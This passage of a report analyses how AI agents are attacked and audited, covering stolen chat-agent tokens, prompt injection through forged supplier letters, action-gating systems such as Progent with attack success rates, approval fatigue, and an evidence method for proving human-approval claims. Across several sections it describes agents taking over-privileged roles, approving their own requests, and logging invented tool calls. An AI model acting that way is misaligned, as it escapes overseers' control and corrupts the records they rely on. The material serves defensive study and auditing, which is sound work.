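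### The Salesloft Drift token theft

Stolen tokens can do harm long after the theft if nobody cancels them. Salesloft, a sales software company, ran an AI chat agent called Drift, which connected to the Salesforce accounts where customers kept their sales and support records. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's account of the attack, that someone used stolen Drift tokens to export large volumes of data from numerous companies from at least 8 to 18 August 2025. Google's threat intelligence group told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The attackers needed only the chat agent's credentials, and the agent itself hadn't misbehaved.

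Salesloft later confirmed that attackers had entered its development platform between March and June and stolen the tokens, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a notice to clients from the law firm McDermott. The first known use of the tokens was on 8 August, so even one stolen on 30 June must still have worked 39 days later. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August, 12 days after that first use.

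Shortening the life of the access tokens would not have been enough, because the attackers also stole refresh tokens, which a program exchanges for new access tokens without asking the user again. If a refresh token works for months, a thief can keep using it to replace expired five-minute access tokens for that long. An auditor should therefore check how long the longest-lived secret lasts and whether it works from any computer. Of the 20 internet addresses that Larsen and colleagues linked to the attack, 18 were exit points of Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. If Salesforce had accepted Drift's tokens only from Salesloft's servers, it would have refused the connections from Tor.

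The revocation on 20 August also missed some tokens. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the attackers had used tokens from Drift's email integration on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens too and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised. A company with a complete list of Drift's connections could have cancelled them all at once. But Krebs on Security (2025) points out that Salesloft's first notice asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce without telling them that anyone had stolen tokens, so they had little reason to check Drift's other connections.

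Read-only access would not have prevented the damage, because the attackers wanted to read data, which they exported and searched for passwords and access keys to other systems. The accounts payable agent's read permissions therefore need limits too, such as access to one supplier's record at a time instead of the whole list. The attackers deleted the jobs that had run their queries, but this did not affect the logs, so customers could still investigate what the attackers had taken.

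### Finding permissions an agent does not need

A company with hundreds of agents will want software to find excess permissions. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*, tested whether methods could do this from an agent's declared configuration and task, before it ran. They used 1,187 configurations from six sources and scored each method by F1, which combines precision (P, the share of flagged permissions that really are excessive) with recall (R, the share of excessive permissions that the method flags):

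F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A scanner that combined five rules to find excessive permissions had an F1 score of 0.654, only slightly better than the 0.601 from flagging every permission. Its recall was 91 percent, which implies a precision of about 51 percent, compared with 43 percent for flagging everything. If an auditor had 1,000 permissions to review, of which 430 were excessive, the scanner would flag about 767, of which about 391 would be excessive and 376 necessary. The auditor would have about 23 percent fewer permissions to review but would miss about 39 excessive ones.

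A language model did somewhat better, scoring 0.695 to the scanner's 0.648 on the 1,182 configurations that both judged. This model had not helped label the data. Two other models had decided which permissions were excessive in three of the sources, so their scores would have partly measured agreement with their own labels.

The overall scores also hide large differences between sources. Zhao reran the scanner and published its results for each one.

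| Source | Flag everything | Scanner |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI agents | 0.388 | 0.448 |
| n8n automation templates | 0.154 | 0.411 |
| MCP tool servers | 0.654 | 0.644 |
| InjecAgent test cases | 0.750 | 0.961 |
| SWE-agent coding runs | 0.574 | 0.570 |
| Synthetic configurations | 0.763 | 0.842 |

On two sources, the scanner did slightly worse than flagging everything. Its best score came from InjecAgent, where the configurations always listed the necessary tool first. A rule based only on list order got a perfect score there, so a high score on that source is weak evidence of how well a method would work on real agents. Zhao and colleagues consider the CrewAI and n8n results the best evidence about the methods, although agreement between the labelling models was also lowest for those configurations.

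Given these error rates, a company should ask the agent's owner about the permissions a scanner flags rather than remove them automatically. Once an agent is running, the owner can also check the gateway's record of which permissions it uses. A permission unused for 90 days is a good candidate for removal, but the agent might need it for year-end accounts. The SWE-agent labels had a similar weakness, because they marked a permission as excessive if the agent had not used it in one run.

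An agent should not choose its own permissions. Anthropic reports that when someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, it chose a role with full administrative control, and an automated check blocked the request. The agencies would also prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges.

### The confused deputy

An agent with only the permissions it needs can still use them for the wrong person. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate authority is tricked into using it for someone who lacks that authority. For example, the thief who wrote the supplier's letter with the hidden instruction has no account in the payment system, but the agent does. In the agencies' procurement scenario, the attackers act under a trusted agent's identity, so the audit logs appear legitimate and detection takes longer.

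One remedy is to check the user's rights as well as the agent's. If an insider with no right to delete firewall logs asked a patching agent to delete them, the agent would refuse. This remedy would not stop a thief whose letter leads an agent to propose new bank details. The clerk who started the task may be allowed to propose them, so both checks would pass.

Checking the content of an action can offer more protection. If the agent is handling a letter from supplier 114, the payment system or a gateway can reject changes to any other supplier's record. That would block the hidden instruction to redirect three other suppliers' payments. But a forged letter in supplier 114's name would still pass, so someone has to call the supplier on a number the company already had to confirm the new account.

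### Checking each action before it runs

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) specifies a system that intercepts each of an agent's actions before execution, evaluates it against a set of policies and records the decision in a tamper-evident receipt. Errico assumes that the model and the software around it may be compromised, so the check has to work whatever instructions the agent has read.

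A policy takes the requested action and the session's context and returns one of five decisions. The examples below show what each decision might look like for the accounts payable agent as it works on supplier 114's letter.

| Decision | Effect | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | The action runs | The agent reads supplier 114's record |
| Deny | The action does not run | The agent tries to change supplier 127's bank details |
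| Modify | The system changes the request, then runs it | The agent asks for all supplier records and receives only supplier 114's |
| Step up | A person must authorise the action | The agent requests new bank details for supplier 114 |
| Defer | The action waits until more information is available | The new account is in another company's name, so the request waits for a call to the supplier |

A company could express the denial as a policy in the style of Errico's samples:

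```
policy: block_other_suppliers
  match:
    action.tool == "supplier_records"
    AND action.operation == "update"
    AND action.params.supplier != context.current_supplier
  decision: DENY
  priority: 100
  reason: "Supplier does not match the current letter"
```

The priority settles conflicts when several policies match. The policy is only as reliable as `context.current_supplier`. If the agent fills in that field from the text of the letter, the thief can influence it, so the value should come from somewhere else, such as the clerk's assignment of the letter to a supplier.

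The same difficulty affects AARM's broader use of context. Errico would let context tighten a permission, for example by blocking an external email after the agent has read customers' personal data. He would also let it loosen one, for example by allowing a normally forbidden deletion that the user had clearly asked for. Loosening is riskier because the context includes tool results, which an attacker may have written. Anthropic's automated check for its coding agent, Claude Code, receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removed the agent's own messages so that the agent couldn't argue for a bad action. It also found that including those messages and the tool results made the check worse at catching actions the user hadn't authorised.

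AARM can also measure how far an action has drifted from the user's original request. This might detect an agent that sends customer data to a stranger while preparing a sales report. It is unlikely to detect a false account number in a letter about new bank details, because the task seems to require changing the account.

Errico set out to define the requirements for such a system rather than build one, so AARM provides no evidence that these checks work.

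### Progent's test results

In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) built and tested a related system whose rules specify which tools an agent may call and with what arguments. Ordinary software checks every call against the rules and blocks any call that matches none. For instance, a rule might let the agent update only the record for supplier number 114.

Writing separate rules for every task would take too much time, so a language model drafts them from the user's request. It proposes changes as the agent learns more. A hidden instruction could mislead this model too, so Progent uses a solver, a program for logical problems, to compare each proposed policy with the current one. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

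A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A new policy must not allow anything the old one blocked unless the change is approved. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can therefore only shrink or stay the same, even if an attacker controls the model that writes the policies.

Shi and colleagues measured how often prompt injection attacks succeeded on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and ASB.

| Benchmark and agent model | No defence | With Progent |
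|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| AgentDojo, Meta-SecAlign-70B | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| ASB, GPT-4o | 70.3% | 3.9% |

In these tests, Progent approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The results show that the drafted rules usually excluded the attacks, but they do not test the guarantee about shrinking permissions, which offers no protection when every expansion is approved. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Only 6 percent of policy updates were expansions, so the reviewer would have few to read.

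The accounts payable agent might need approval more often. When it reads a genuine letter about new bank details, it needs a new permission, and a forged letter leads to the same request. The solver detects that the request would expand the agent's permissions in both cases, but it cannot distinguish the genuine letter from the forged one. Shi and colleagues saw a similar problem on ASB, where most of the successful attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

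*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes other limits of Progent. Progent covers only tool calls, so it does not address an attack that makes the agent give the clerk false advice. Its guarantees also depend on correct and complete policies, and people make mistakes when they write them by hand.

Prompt injection still sometimes succeeds against models newer than those in the Progent tests. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026, attacks succeeded 19.03 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access and 5.83 percent with OpenAI's automatic review. Against Anthropic's latest models without additional safeguards, they succeeded an average of 0.09 percent of the time. Attackers can try many times, so even a low success rate is a reason to limit what a successful attack can do.

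### How carefully people approve

Step-up decisions and Progent's expansions both rely on someone reading the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, and an earlier figure from the company was 93 percent. These rates don't prove that users are careless, since most of the requests were probably harmless.

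Anthropic directly tested how closely 1,053 paid participants read approval prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Of the participants, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, a decline known as approval fatigue.

The testers had less to lose in an artificial environment than on their own systems, but they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic also used the study to promote its automated check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands, so an independent replication would be valuable. Still, unless the study's error is very large, 13.6 percent is not an acceptable rate for fraudulent bank details.

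Fewer and clearer requests may help. The same users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents, but 3 percent of its individual permission requests. They may reject many plans because they prefer another approach rather than because they see a danger, but rejecting a plan suggests that they read it.

For a change of bank details, the approval screen should show the old and new account numbers from the payment system's own data. Errico cites research in which attackers manipulated approval prompts so that users saw one action while another ran. The company could also require the approver to type the account number the supplier gave by phone, which takes more thought than clicking a button. An auditor could then submit a few fake requests, with safeguards against any real change, and count how many the approvers reject.

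### What tight limits cost

People find ways around limits that interrupt them too often. Anthropic found that 62 percent of Claude Code users had either used a mode that skips permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips checks. A company that requires approval for everything may therefore have less control than one that requires it only for a few serious actions.

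Automated checks have drawbacks too. In Anthropic's earlier tests, a fast first filter blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 percent of actions that went beyond what users had authorised. Adding a slower second check of the actions the first one flagged reduced the false blocks to 0.4 percent but raised the misses to 17 percent. The 17 percent figure is uncertain because the test included only 52 unauthorised actions.

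The accounts payable agent takes 2,200 actions a day, so the fast filter alone would block about 187 legitimate actions daily, while the two together would block about nine. The rates behind these estimates come from programming work, so an operator would have to measure the rates on its own agent's work.

More precise limits can reduce the conflict between safety and usefulness. Shi and colleagues compared Progent with a defence that removed whole tools from the agent before it started. That defence stopped fewer attacks and prevented more legitimate work, because it couldn't allow a tool for one purpose and block it for another. With Progent, agents could still complete most ordinary tasks. But such limits need upkeep. Anthropic calls sandboxes, which isolate an agent from the rest of a system, safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

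For the accounts payable agent, the time-consuming checks can be limited to actions that are hard to undo. The agencies recommend sorting actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and expanding an agent's access in stages. Drafts need no approval because a person can delete them. If 12 letters a day contain new bank details and each takes five minutes to confirm by phone, the approvals take an hour a day. The payment system could also wait two days before sending money to a new account. This would give the real supplier time to object if the company notifies it through its old contact details.

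## Testing the claim that a person approves every external email

A company that makes its agents wait for approval will probably want to tell its customers, and an auditor may then have to check the statement. Zhao works through a case in which a firm states that "a person approves every external email". The firm's agent reads the documents in one case folder, summarises them and emails them to people outside the firm. Zhao constructed all the records for teaching and ran no agent, so the case illustrates the method but does not measure how often it gives the right answer.

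On 6 March 2026, the agent emails a document to a press address after a user clicks a confirmation in its chat window. The firm's statement doesn't define approval, so it's unclear whether the click counts. The statement also doesn't specify whether one approval can cover ten documents, or which months "every" includes.

### Rewriting the claim

Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable when it specifies four things before anyone uses the records to judge it. The auditor must also be able to obtain those records.

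| Element | Entry for the firm's claim |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3: before the agent sends an attachment outside the firm, a signed-in person must approve a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's hash |
| Actions and period | Every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address from 1 to 31 March 2026 |
| Records and their writers | The agent log, from the agent; the grant log, from the authorization server; the delivery log, from the mail gateway that every external email must pass |
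| Decision rule | The conditions for calling the claim supported, contradicted or undecidable |

The rewritten claim is much narrower than the original. It leaves out emails without attachments, so the agent could paste a whole document into the body of a message without breaking P-7. It also lets a person approve several documents for one recipient at once. Customers who hear that an auditor supported the claim might assume the verdict covers every email, so the firm should publish the rewritten version beside the original.

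The grant log and the delivery log are independent of the agent and its harness, but the firm controls both. Its identity team exports the grant log, and its IT department exports the delivery log. Zhao treats only the agent and the team that runs it as the audited party, which suits an internal audit better than an external one.

Auditors need different records to check other common claims. To check that "the deployed agent is the one we documented", for example, an auditor would compare the model, tool definitions and approval settings in the run's records with those in the documentation.

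### The three verdicts

The records contradict the claim if they show that at least one email in scope violated policy P-7. They support it if there is evidence that they capture every email in scope, and each of those emails complied with the policy. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor must name the missing record.

A violation may be the absence of something, such as a grant. To confirm that a grant is absent, the auditor needs a complete grant log for the whole period in which it could have been made. If grants last thirty days, a person could have approved a March email in February, so the auditor would also need February's log.

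### Five states of the evidence

Zhao applies this rule to five sets of evidence, labelled A to E.

| State | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's configuration | March claim undecidable |
| B | Three records agree about email tx-19 | This email met P-7 |
| C | Email tx-23 has a confirmation in the chat window but no grant | March claim contradicted |
| D | The entry for tx-31 names no grant, and part of the grant log is missing | Undecidable for this email |
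| E | The signed agent log contains three emails, but the gateway's log contains four | Undecidable for the fourth email |

In State A, the configuration includes an approval step but lets the agent email any domain, although its task involves only one outside lawyer. An auditor could report the excessive permission. But the configuration doesn't record what the agent sent, so it can't show whether a claim about March is true.

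In State B, the agent log lists a grant for tx-19. The authorization server logged at 10:02:11 that the user Alvarez had approved that grant for the same recipient and attachment hash. The gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15 and computed the hash from the file itself. The matching hashes rule out the agent getting approval for one document and sending another. This confirms approval for only one email, and the claim is true only if the same holds for every other delivery in March.

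State C concerns the email to the press address. The agent log contains the confirmation under Alvarez's account, and the gateway's log shows that the email was delivered. The grant log is complete for the period in which a grant could have existed and contains none for this email, so the claim about March is false, whatever the other records contain. The violation comes from P-7, which requires a grant, although under the AIMS draft a click in the agent's own interface also isn't authorization by itself. The verdict doesn't imply that Alvarez objected to the email, which may have been exactly what Alvarez wanted.

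In State D, the agent's entry for tx-31 lists no grant and lacks the identifier that would link it to the other logs. The authorization server's log for that hour disappeared during a storage migration. A grant might have existed, so Zhao considers it an error to report a violation. The lost log is a separate finding about record keeping.

This treatment is fair to an operator who loses a log by accident, but it could also reward deliberate loss, since "undecidable" sounds better than "contradicted". The firm could remove that incentive by changing the policy to require a grant that the auditor can retrieve, so that losing the log would itself break the policy.

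State E is the only one in which the records conflict. The agent log's signature and hash chain are valid, but the gateway delivered a fourth email from the agent's account that the log doesn't show. The agent may have sent it by a route that the harness doesn't log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The server has no matching grant, so if the agent sent the email, it broke P-7. The auditor can't tell whether it did, because people share the account. If nobody else could have used the account, the same evidence would have contradicted the claim, provided that the grant log was complete.

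### Two histories with the same records

Zhao proves that some claims are undecidable however carefully an auditor reads the records. The proof assumes that the audited party may leave actions out of its log but never logs one it did not take. Independent writers accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party can't alter their records. If such a writer logs an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder gave that approval.

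A decision rule is sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one. Suppose an auditor has only the agent log.

1. In one possible history of March, the agent sends emails 1 and 2, both with valid grants, and logs both. The claim is true.
2. In another, it also sends email 3 without a grant and leaves it out of the log. The claim is false.
3. The agent log is identical in both histories, so the rule must return the same verdict for both.
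4. "Supported" would be wrong for the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong for the first, so a sound rule can return only "undecidable".

The argument holds for any two histories that leave the same records when the claim is true in only one of them.

The first condition is coverage. If the agent could always have sent one more unapproved email without changing the independent records, no sound rule can support the claim. The auditor needs evidence that rules out the extra email, such as a gateway log that would have recorded it.

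The second condition concerns approval. To support the claim, an independent record has to tie the approval to the action's arguments, here the recipient and the attachment. If only the agent log records that Alvarez approved an email, the records would be the same whether Alvarez approved it or the agent's interface logged a confirmation that nobody gave. They would also be the same if the authorization server logged an approval without the recipient, since Alvarez might have approved sending the file to a colleague instead. The AIMS draft's minimum audit fields include the requested action but not its arguments, so a firm could log everything on that list and still be unable to support this claim.

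For the third condition, suppose the harness signs the agent log, links its entries in a hash chain and gives an outsider a checkpoint. The signature, chain and checkpoint all verify in both histories, because email 3 never had an entry to change or remove. Checking integrity therefore can't replace a separate test of completeness. The hash chain in Dai and colleagues' experiment likewise verified on every false log.

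### Refuting a claim and supporting it

Refuting a claim about every email takes much less evidence than supporting it. If the gateway's log shows that the agent sent email 3, and a complete grant log contains no grant for it, these logs prove the claim false, even if records about other emails are missing.

To support the claim, the auditor has to match every delivery to an approval. Suppose the agent sent 400 emails with attachments in March, and each independently had a 99.9 percent chance that all its records survived. The chance that all 400 sets survived is 0.999^400, or about 67 percent. In about one month out of three, the auditor could not tell whether the claim was true, even if the agent had never broken the policy.

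Financial auditors avoid this problem by sampling and by tolerating errors too small to matter, both of which Zhao leaves out. A firm could instead claim that at least 99 percent of the emails met P-7. Then 396 matched emails out of 400 would support the claim, even if the other four remained unresolved. But the claim would also be true if the agent had sent four confidential documents without approval.

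### How safe the assumptions are

The proof depends most on accurate logs written by systems independent of the agent. A mail gateway's log can be accurate but incomplete, because the gateway records only what passes through it. An agent with a web browser might send a document through a webmail site instead. To reduce this risk, an auditor can try to send test messages from the agent's environment by other routes and check whether the network blocks them.

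Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, offers a simple measure of coverage:

C = M / N

N is the number of events that an independent source leads the auditor to expect, and M is the number of those for which the auditor has a valid record. In State E, the gateway's log gives N = 4 and the agent log gives M = 3, so C is 75 percent. If the auditor also took N from the agent log, C would be 100 percent, because neither number would include the email missing from that log. Even with an independent N, full coverage doesn't prove that there were no other emails.

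An independent writer may also record something false. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) cites a survey of 100 practitioners, some of whom described colleagues falsifying records or adjusting their timing and content. The survey covered record-keeping for accountability in general, not mail gateways, but an auditor has good reason to ask who can edit the gateway's log and the grant log.

The assumption that a person gives each approval is also uncertain. If the agent controls a browser in which Alvarez is signed in, it might approve the grant itself, and the records would look exactly like those in State B. Requiring approval on a separate device would make it harder for the agent to approve its own requests.

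The assumption that an agent never logs an invented action is also unrealistic, since METR found false tool calls in the transcripts of OpenAI's agents. Dropping this assumption only adds possible histories. That can't make a claim easier to support, so it doesn't weaken the three conditions, but it does make a claim harder to refute. In State C, the gateway confirms the delivery, but the evidence that the agent sent the email comes from the agent's own log. An invented entry seems unlikely there, but the firm could remove the doubt by giving the agent an account that nobody else can use.

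Even if every assumption holds, no record shows what Alvarez understood when approving the grant. Brömme likewise treats a recorded approval as evidence of the decision but not of whether the approver understood its consequences. The four seconds between approval and delivery in State B don't show how long Alvarez looked at the document beforehand. Zhao prefers one approval for a defined batch to separate approval of every action, partly because constant requests may lead people to trust the agent too readily. That is plausible given the evidence of approval fatigue, but an approver can miss one wrong document in a large batch.

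### The Auditable Agents framework

Zhao's method extends the framework in *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). *Auditable Agents* defines a system as auditable if it keeps enough trustworthy evidence for someone to establish later what happened and who was responsible. It divides auditability into five dimensions, each of which answers a question about an action.

| Dimension | Auditor's question | What the email case requires |
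|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The recipient and the attachment |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Any blocked attempts, retries and approvals before the email |
| Policy checkability | Can the record decide compliance? | Every field that P-7 depends on |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The user, the agent and anyone else in the chain |
| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | Protection against later changes |

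The framework has separate measures for whether a log entry exists and whether it is useful. If a log lists all 400 emails but omits their recipients and attachments, its coverage is 100 percent, but an auditor can't reconstruct any of them.

Nian and colleagues prove that one missing field can make a policy uncheckable. If a policy needs the recipient's address and no relevant entry anywhere in the record contains it, the policy is undecidable, however many entries there are. The missing field can be in a log other than the agent's. In State D, for example, a surviving grant log could have supplied what the agent's entry lacked.

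The proof follows almost directly from the definition, under which a policy is decidable only when all its required fields are present. This is stricter than an auditor needs to find violations. If the only grant that could cover an email names one recipient and the gateway delivered it to another, the email broke P-7 even if the attachment's hash is missing. Zhao's rule allows that verdict. A field can also be present without containing anything useful. Brandes found that an automated format check accepted a decision record in which the claim, the rule and the limits were all empty.

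Zhao's main addition is to extend the audit from single actions to claims about many. A complete, trustworthy record of tx-19 is enough to judge that email, but testing a claim about every email sent in March also requires evidence that no other email is missing from the records.

### The 617 findings and the 8.3 milliseconds

To show that agent software often lacks even basic security, Nian and colleagues cite a scan of six open-source projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. The scan produced 617 findings, 269 of them critical. About 64 percent concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. Nian and colleagues argue that software with such weaknesses is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. The inference is reasonable, but the scan measured security flaws, not whether an auditor could reconstruct what the agents did.

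The number of real flaws is also uncertain. The scanner reads code and configuration without running the agent. Its developers, Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026), report in *Agent Audit* that the scanner found 40 of 42 known vulnerabilities in a test, with six false alarms, a precision of 87 percent. At that rate, about 537 of the 617 findings would be real.

But when Nian and colleagues used a later version on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, automatic sorting classed 615 of 680 findings as probable false alarms. If the same share applied to the six projects, about 59 findings would remain. That share may not apply elsewhere, because OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions broad access, which explains many of the false alarms.

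In *AgentLens*, a competing team (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tried to confirm vulnerabilities by triggering them in running agents. On LangFlow, another agent project, their tool found 11 vulnerabilities, while Agent Audit found none that the team could validate. The 617 findings are therefore best treated as places to investigate.

Nian and colleagues also argue that it is practical for companies to check and record every action before it runs. As evidence, they cite *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026), which presents a system that intercepts an agent's tool calls and allows them, blocks them or holds them for a person to review. The system signs each record and links it in a hash chain. Across 1,000 calls on a local installation, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99 percent of calls.

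At its median delay per call, AEGIS would delay the accounts payable agent's 200,000 quarterly actions by about 28 minutes in total. This excludes the time a person takes to review a held call, which can be up to five minutes before the request expires. AEGIS also wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, the accounts payable agent would trigger about 26 false alarms a day, but the agent's actual rate could be quite different because all six calls were database queries with a particular structure.

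AEGIS's low delay doesn't show that it catches every call. It intercepts calls through code that it adds to the agent's own software, and Yuan and colleagues say that it doesn't protect against calls that bypass this code. A direct call to a mail server would leave no AEGIS record, so in Zhao's case, the firm would still need the mail gateway to detect it.

A third technique hides a statistical signal in the text each agent generates, so that an auditor can estimate which agent wrote which passage even if the logs are missing. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed between 82 and 87 percent of the tokens correctly. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that it can't check compliance with a policy or repair an altered record. It might help identify the agent that wrote an email, but it couldn't restore the grant missing in State D.

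### What remains untested

The scanner, AEGIS and the text signal all come from the group that proposed the framework, and Nian and colleagues say that independent replication would strengthen their case. They tested each part separately and never audited a deployed system in full. They also studied only open-source software and don't specify how high a system must score on each measure to count as auditable.

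The framework and Zhao's method work best for rules that a computer can check, such as requiring a grant that names the recipient. Neither can yet determine from the recorded fields whether an email disclosed information that would identify a client.

Zhao says that nobody has tested the method on real claims, and proposes an experiment. Researchers would plant known violations in a complete set of records, then delete fields, whole records or the independent log, and re-sign a shortened agent log. They would count how often auditors reached the correct verdict and how often they wrongly reported a violation, and time each check. It would be useful to give another group of auditors the same records without the method, since experienced auditors might already notice that a signed log is missing an email.

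## What the EU AI Act and draft standards require of agent logs

An auditor can settle a claim about an agent only if the company has kept the right records. The EU's AI Act will require some companies to keep logs, and standards bodies in Europe and the United States are drafting more detailed rules. As the email case showed, an agent's own log can't support a claim about every action, so the main question is whether each text requires a record that the agent's operator does not write.

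### Which agents count as high-risk

The AI Act's logging duties apply only to high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use. Annex III lists these uses, which include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A system can also be high-risk if it is a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one.

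If a company gives an agent a login to its recruitment system and has it rank job applicants and reject the weakest, the agent would almost certainly be high-risk because this is an employment use.

The Act's logging duties probably would not cover the accounts payable agent, despite the harm it could do. Updating supplier records is not one of the Act's high-risk uses, and the agent is not part of a regulated product. A 2026 amendment also clarifies that a system meant only for automation or efficiency does not perform a safety function. The duties probably would not cover the coding agents that deleted live data at SaaStr and PocketOS either.

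Classification under the Act depends on a system's intended purpose. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, includes the definition, under which the provider sets the purpose through its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. But a manager might ask an agent sold for email and spreadsheets to sort job applications, so an auditor should check what the agent does as well as what the vendor says it is for.

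The Act also applies to companies outside the EU if people use their AI systems' output in the EU. It would cover an American company whose agent ranks applicants for a job in Paris.

### Three articles on logs

The Act divides duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. "Deployer" is the closest term for an organisation that runs an agent, because "operator" in the Act also covers providers, importers and distributors. A company that builds a hiring agent for its own use is both provider and deployer.

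| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider | A system that can record events automatically | The system's lifetime |
| 19 | The provider | Keeping the automatic logs it controls | As long as suits the system's purpose, and at least six months |
| 26(6) | The deployer | Keeping the automatic logs it controls | The same |

Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the six-month minimum. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*, providers that are financial institutions keep these logs with the documentation that financial services law requires. Article 26(6) has a matching rule for deployers.

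The European Commission's *Article 12* requires logs to cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after release, and monitor its operation in use. It leaves most of the logs' content to the provider. For the hiring agent, the events could reasonably include each rejection and each change of model, but the article mentions neither.

The EU AI Act specifies log fields only for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces with a database. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

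The six-month minimum is slightly longer than Microsoft Purview's default retention period of 180 days, since six calendar months are 181 to 184 days. A company that relied on Purview's entries to comply would have to extend that period.

None of the three articles requires a record from a source other than the operator. The European Commission's *Article 26* refers to "the logs automatically generated by that high-risk AI system", and an agent's harness usually writes these. Suppose the hiring agent rejects 300 applicants and its harness logs 280 of the rejections. The recruitment system's own history would show all 300, but that history is not the agent's log, so Articles 19 and 26(6) do not require anyone to keep it. Article 12 also doesn't mention protecting entries from later changes.

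A log of approvals would not be enough to show human oversight either, because it is not evidence that the approver could understand the system's limits or stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Zhao points out that Article 14 requires both abilities of the people who oversee a high-risk system.

### The new dates

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) came into force six days earlier and postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, such as the hiring agent, and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The updated copy in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* shows that the wording of Article 12 did not change.

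Some systems will be exempt for longer. If a vendor first sells a hiring agent on 1 December 2027, it can keep selling that agent without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Vendors often change their agents, so the exemption could end quickly. But the amendment's recital on this exemption gives no examples of a significant change, so it is unclear whether replacing the language model would count.

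The amendment mentions agentic AI in a list of codes that describe which kinds of system a certification body may assess, but the list adds no logging duties.

### The two logging standards

The European Union said that late technical standards were one of the main reasons for the delay. Providers need these standards because the Act sets general requirements and leaves the technical solutions to the standards. For example, a standard could specify which events to log, since Article 12 leaves this open.

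Two standards on logging were still drafts in September 2026. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, had been at stage 50.20, part of the final-draft stage, since 28 August. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC listed prEN 18229-1, the logging part of a framework for trustworthy AI, as "Under Approval" on 29 September. Zhao reports both stages but gives no publication dates and could not read either text, so it is unclear whether either standard requires a record from a second writer. A company designing logs for a high-risk agent should check with the standards bodies whether the final texts have been published since.

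### The IETF audit architecture

The IETF draft *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* gives more detail on who records what. Mirja Kühlewind of the telecoms company Ericsson and Henk Birkholz of the research institute Fraunhofer SIT published the current version on 7 September 2026. It is an individual draft that no IETF working group has adopted, so it is not binding.

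Kühlewind and Birkholz give the example of a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Each company may have a log of its own part, but the user can't tell which agent made the mistake. The draft proposes that every participant record its own behaviour and that the records be connected.

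| Record | What it captures | Who generates it |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Requests, replies, approvals and refusals | The user, in practice through the software the user works with |
| Delegation | The authority one party gives another, with its limits | The agent |
| Authorization transition | Each change in permissions, such as a grant, an approval or a revocation | No single party |
| Action | An operation at the point where it takes effect | The agent, according to the draft's overview |

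External services and tools also keep their own logs of the requests they receive. These logs matter most to an auditor because they show what the service received rather than what the agent reported.

Two identifiers link the records. All records of one job share a trace ID, and each record can carry a parent ID that points to an earlier event. The participants pass these identifiers along with their requests, for example in a web request's headers or inside an access token. For the change of supplier 114's bank details, the records might form this invented chain:

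```
int-1                  clerk asks ap-agent to process the morning's letters
auth-2  parent int-1   second employee approves write access to supplier 114
del-3   parent auth-2  ap-agent passes that access to records-agent until 09:15
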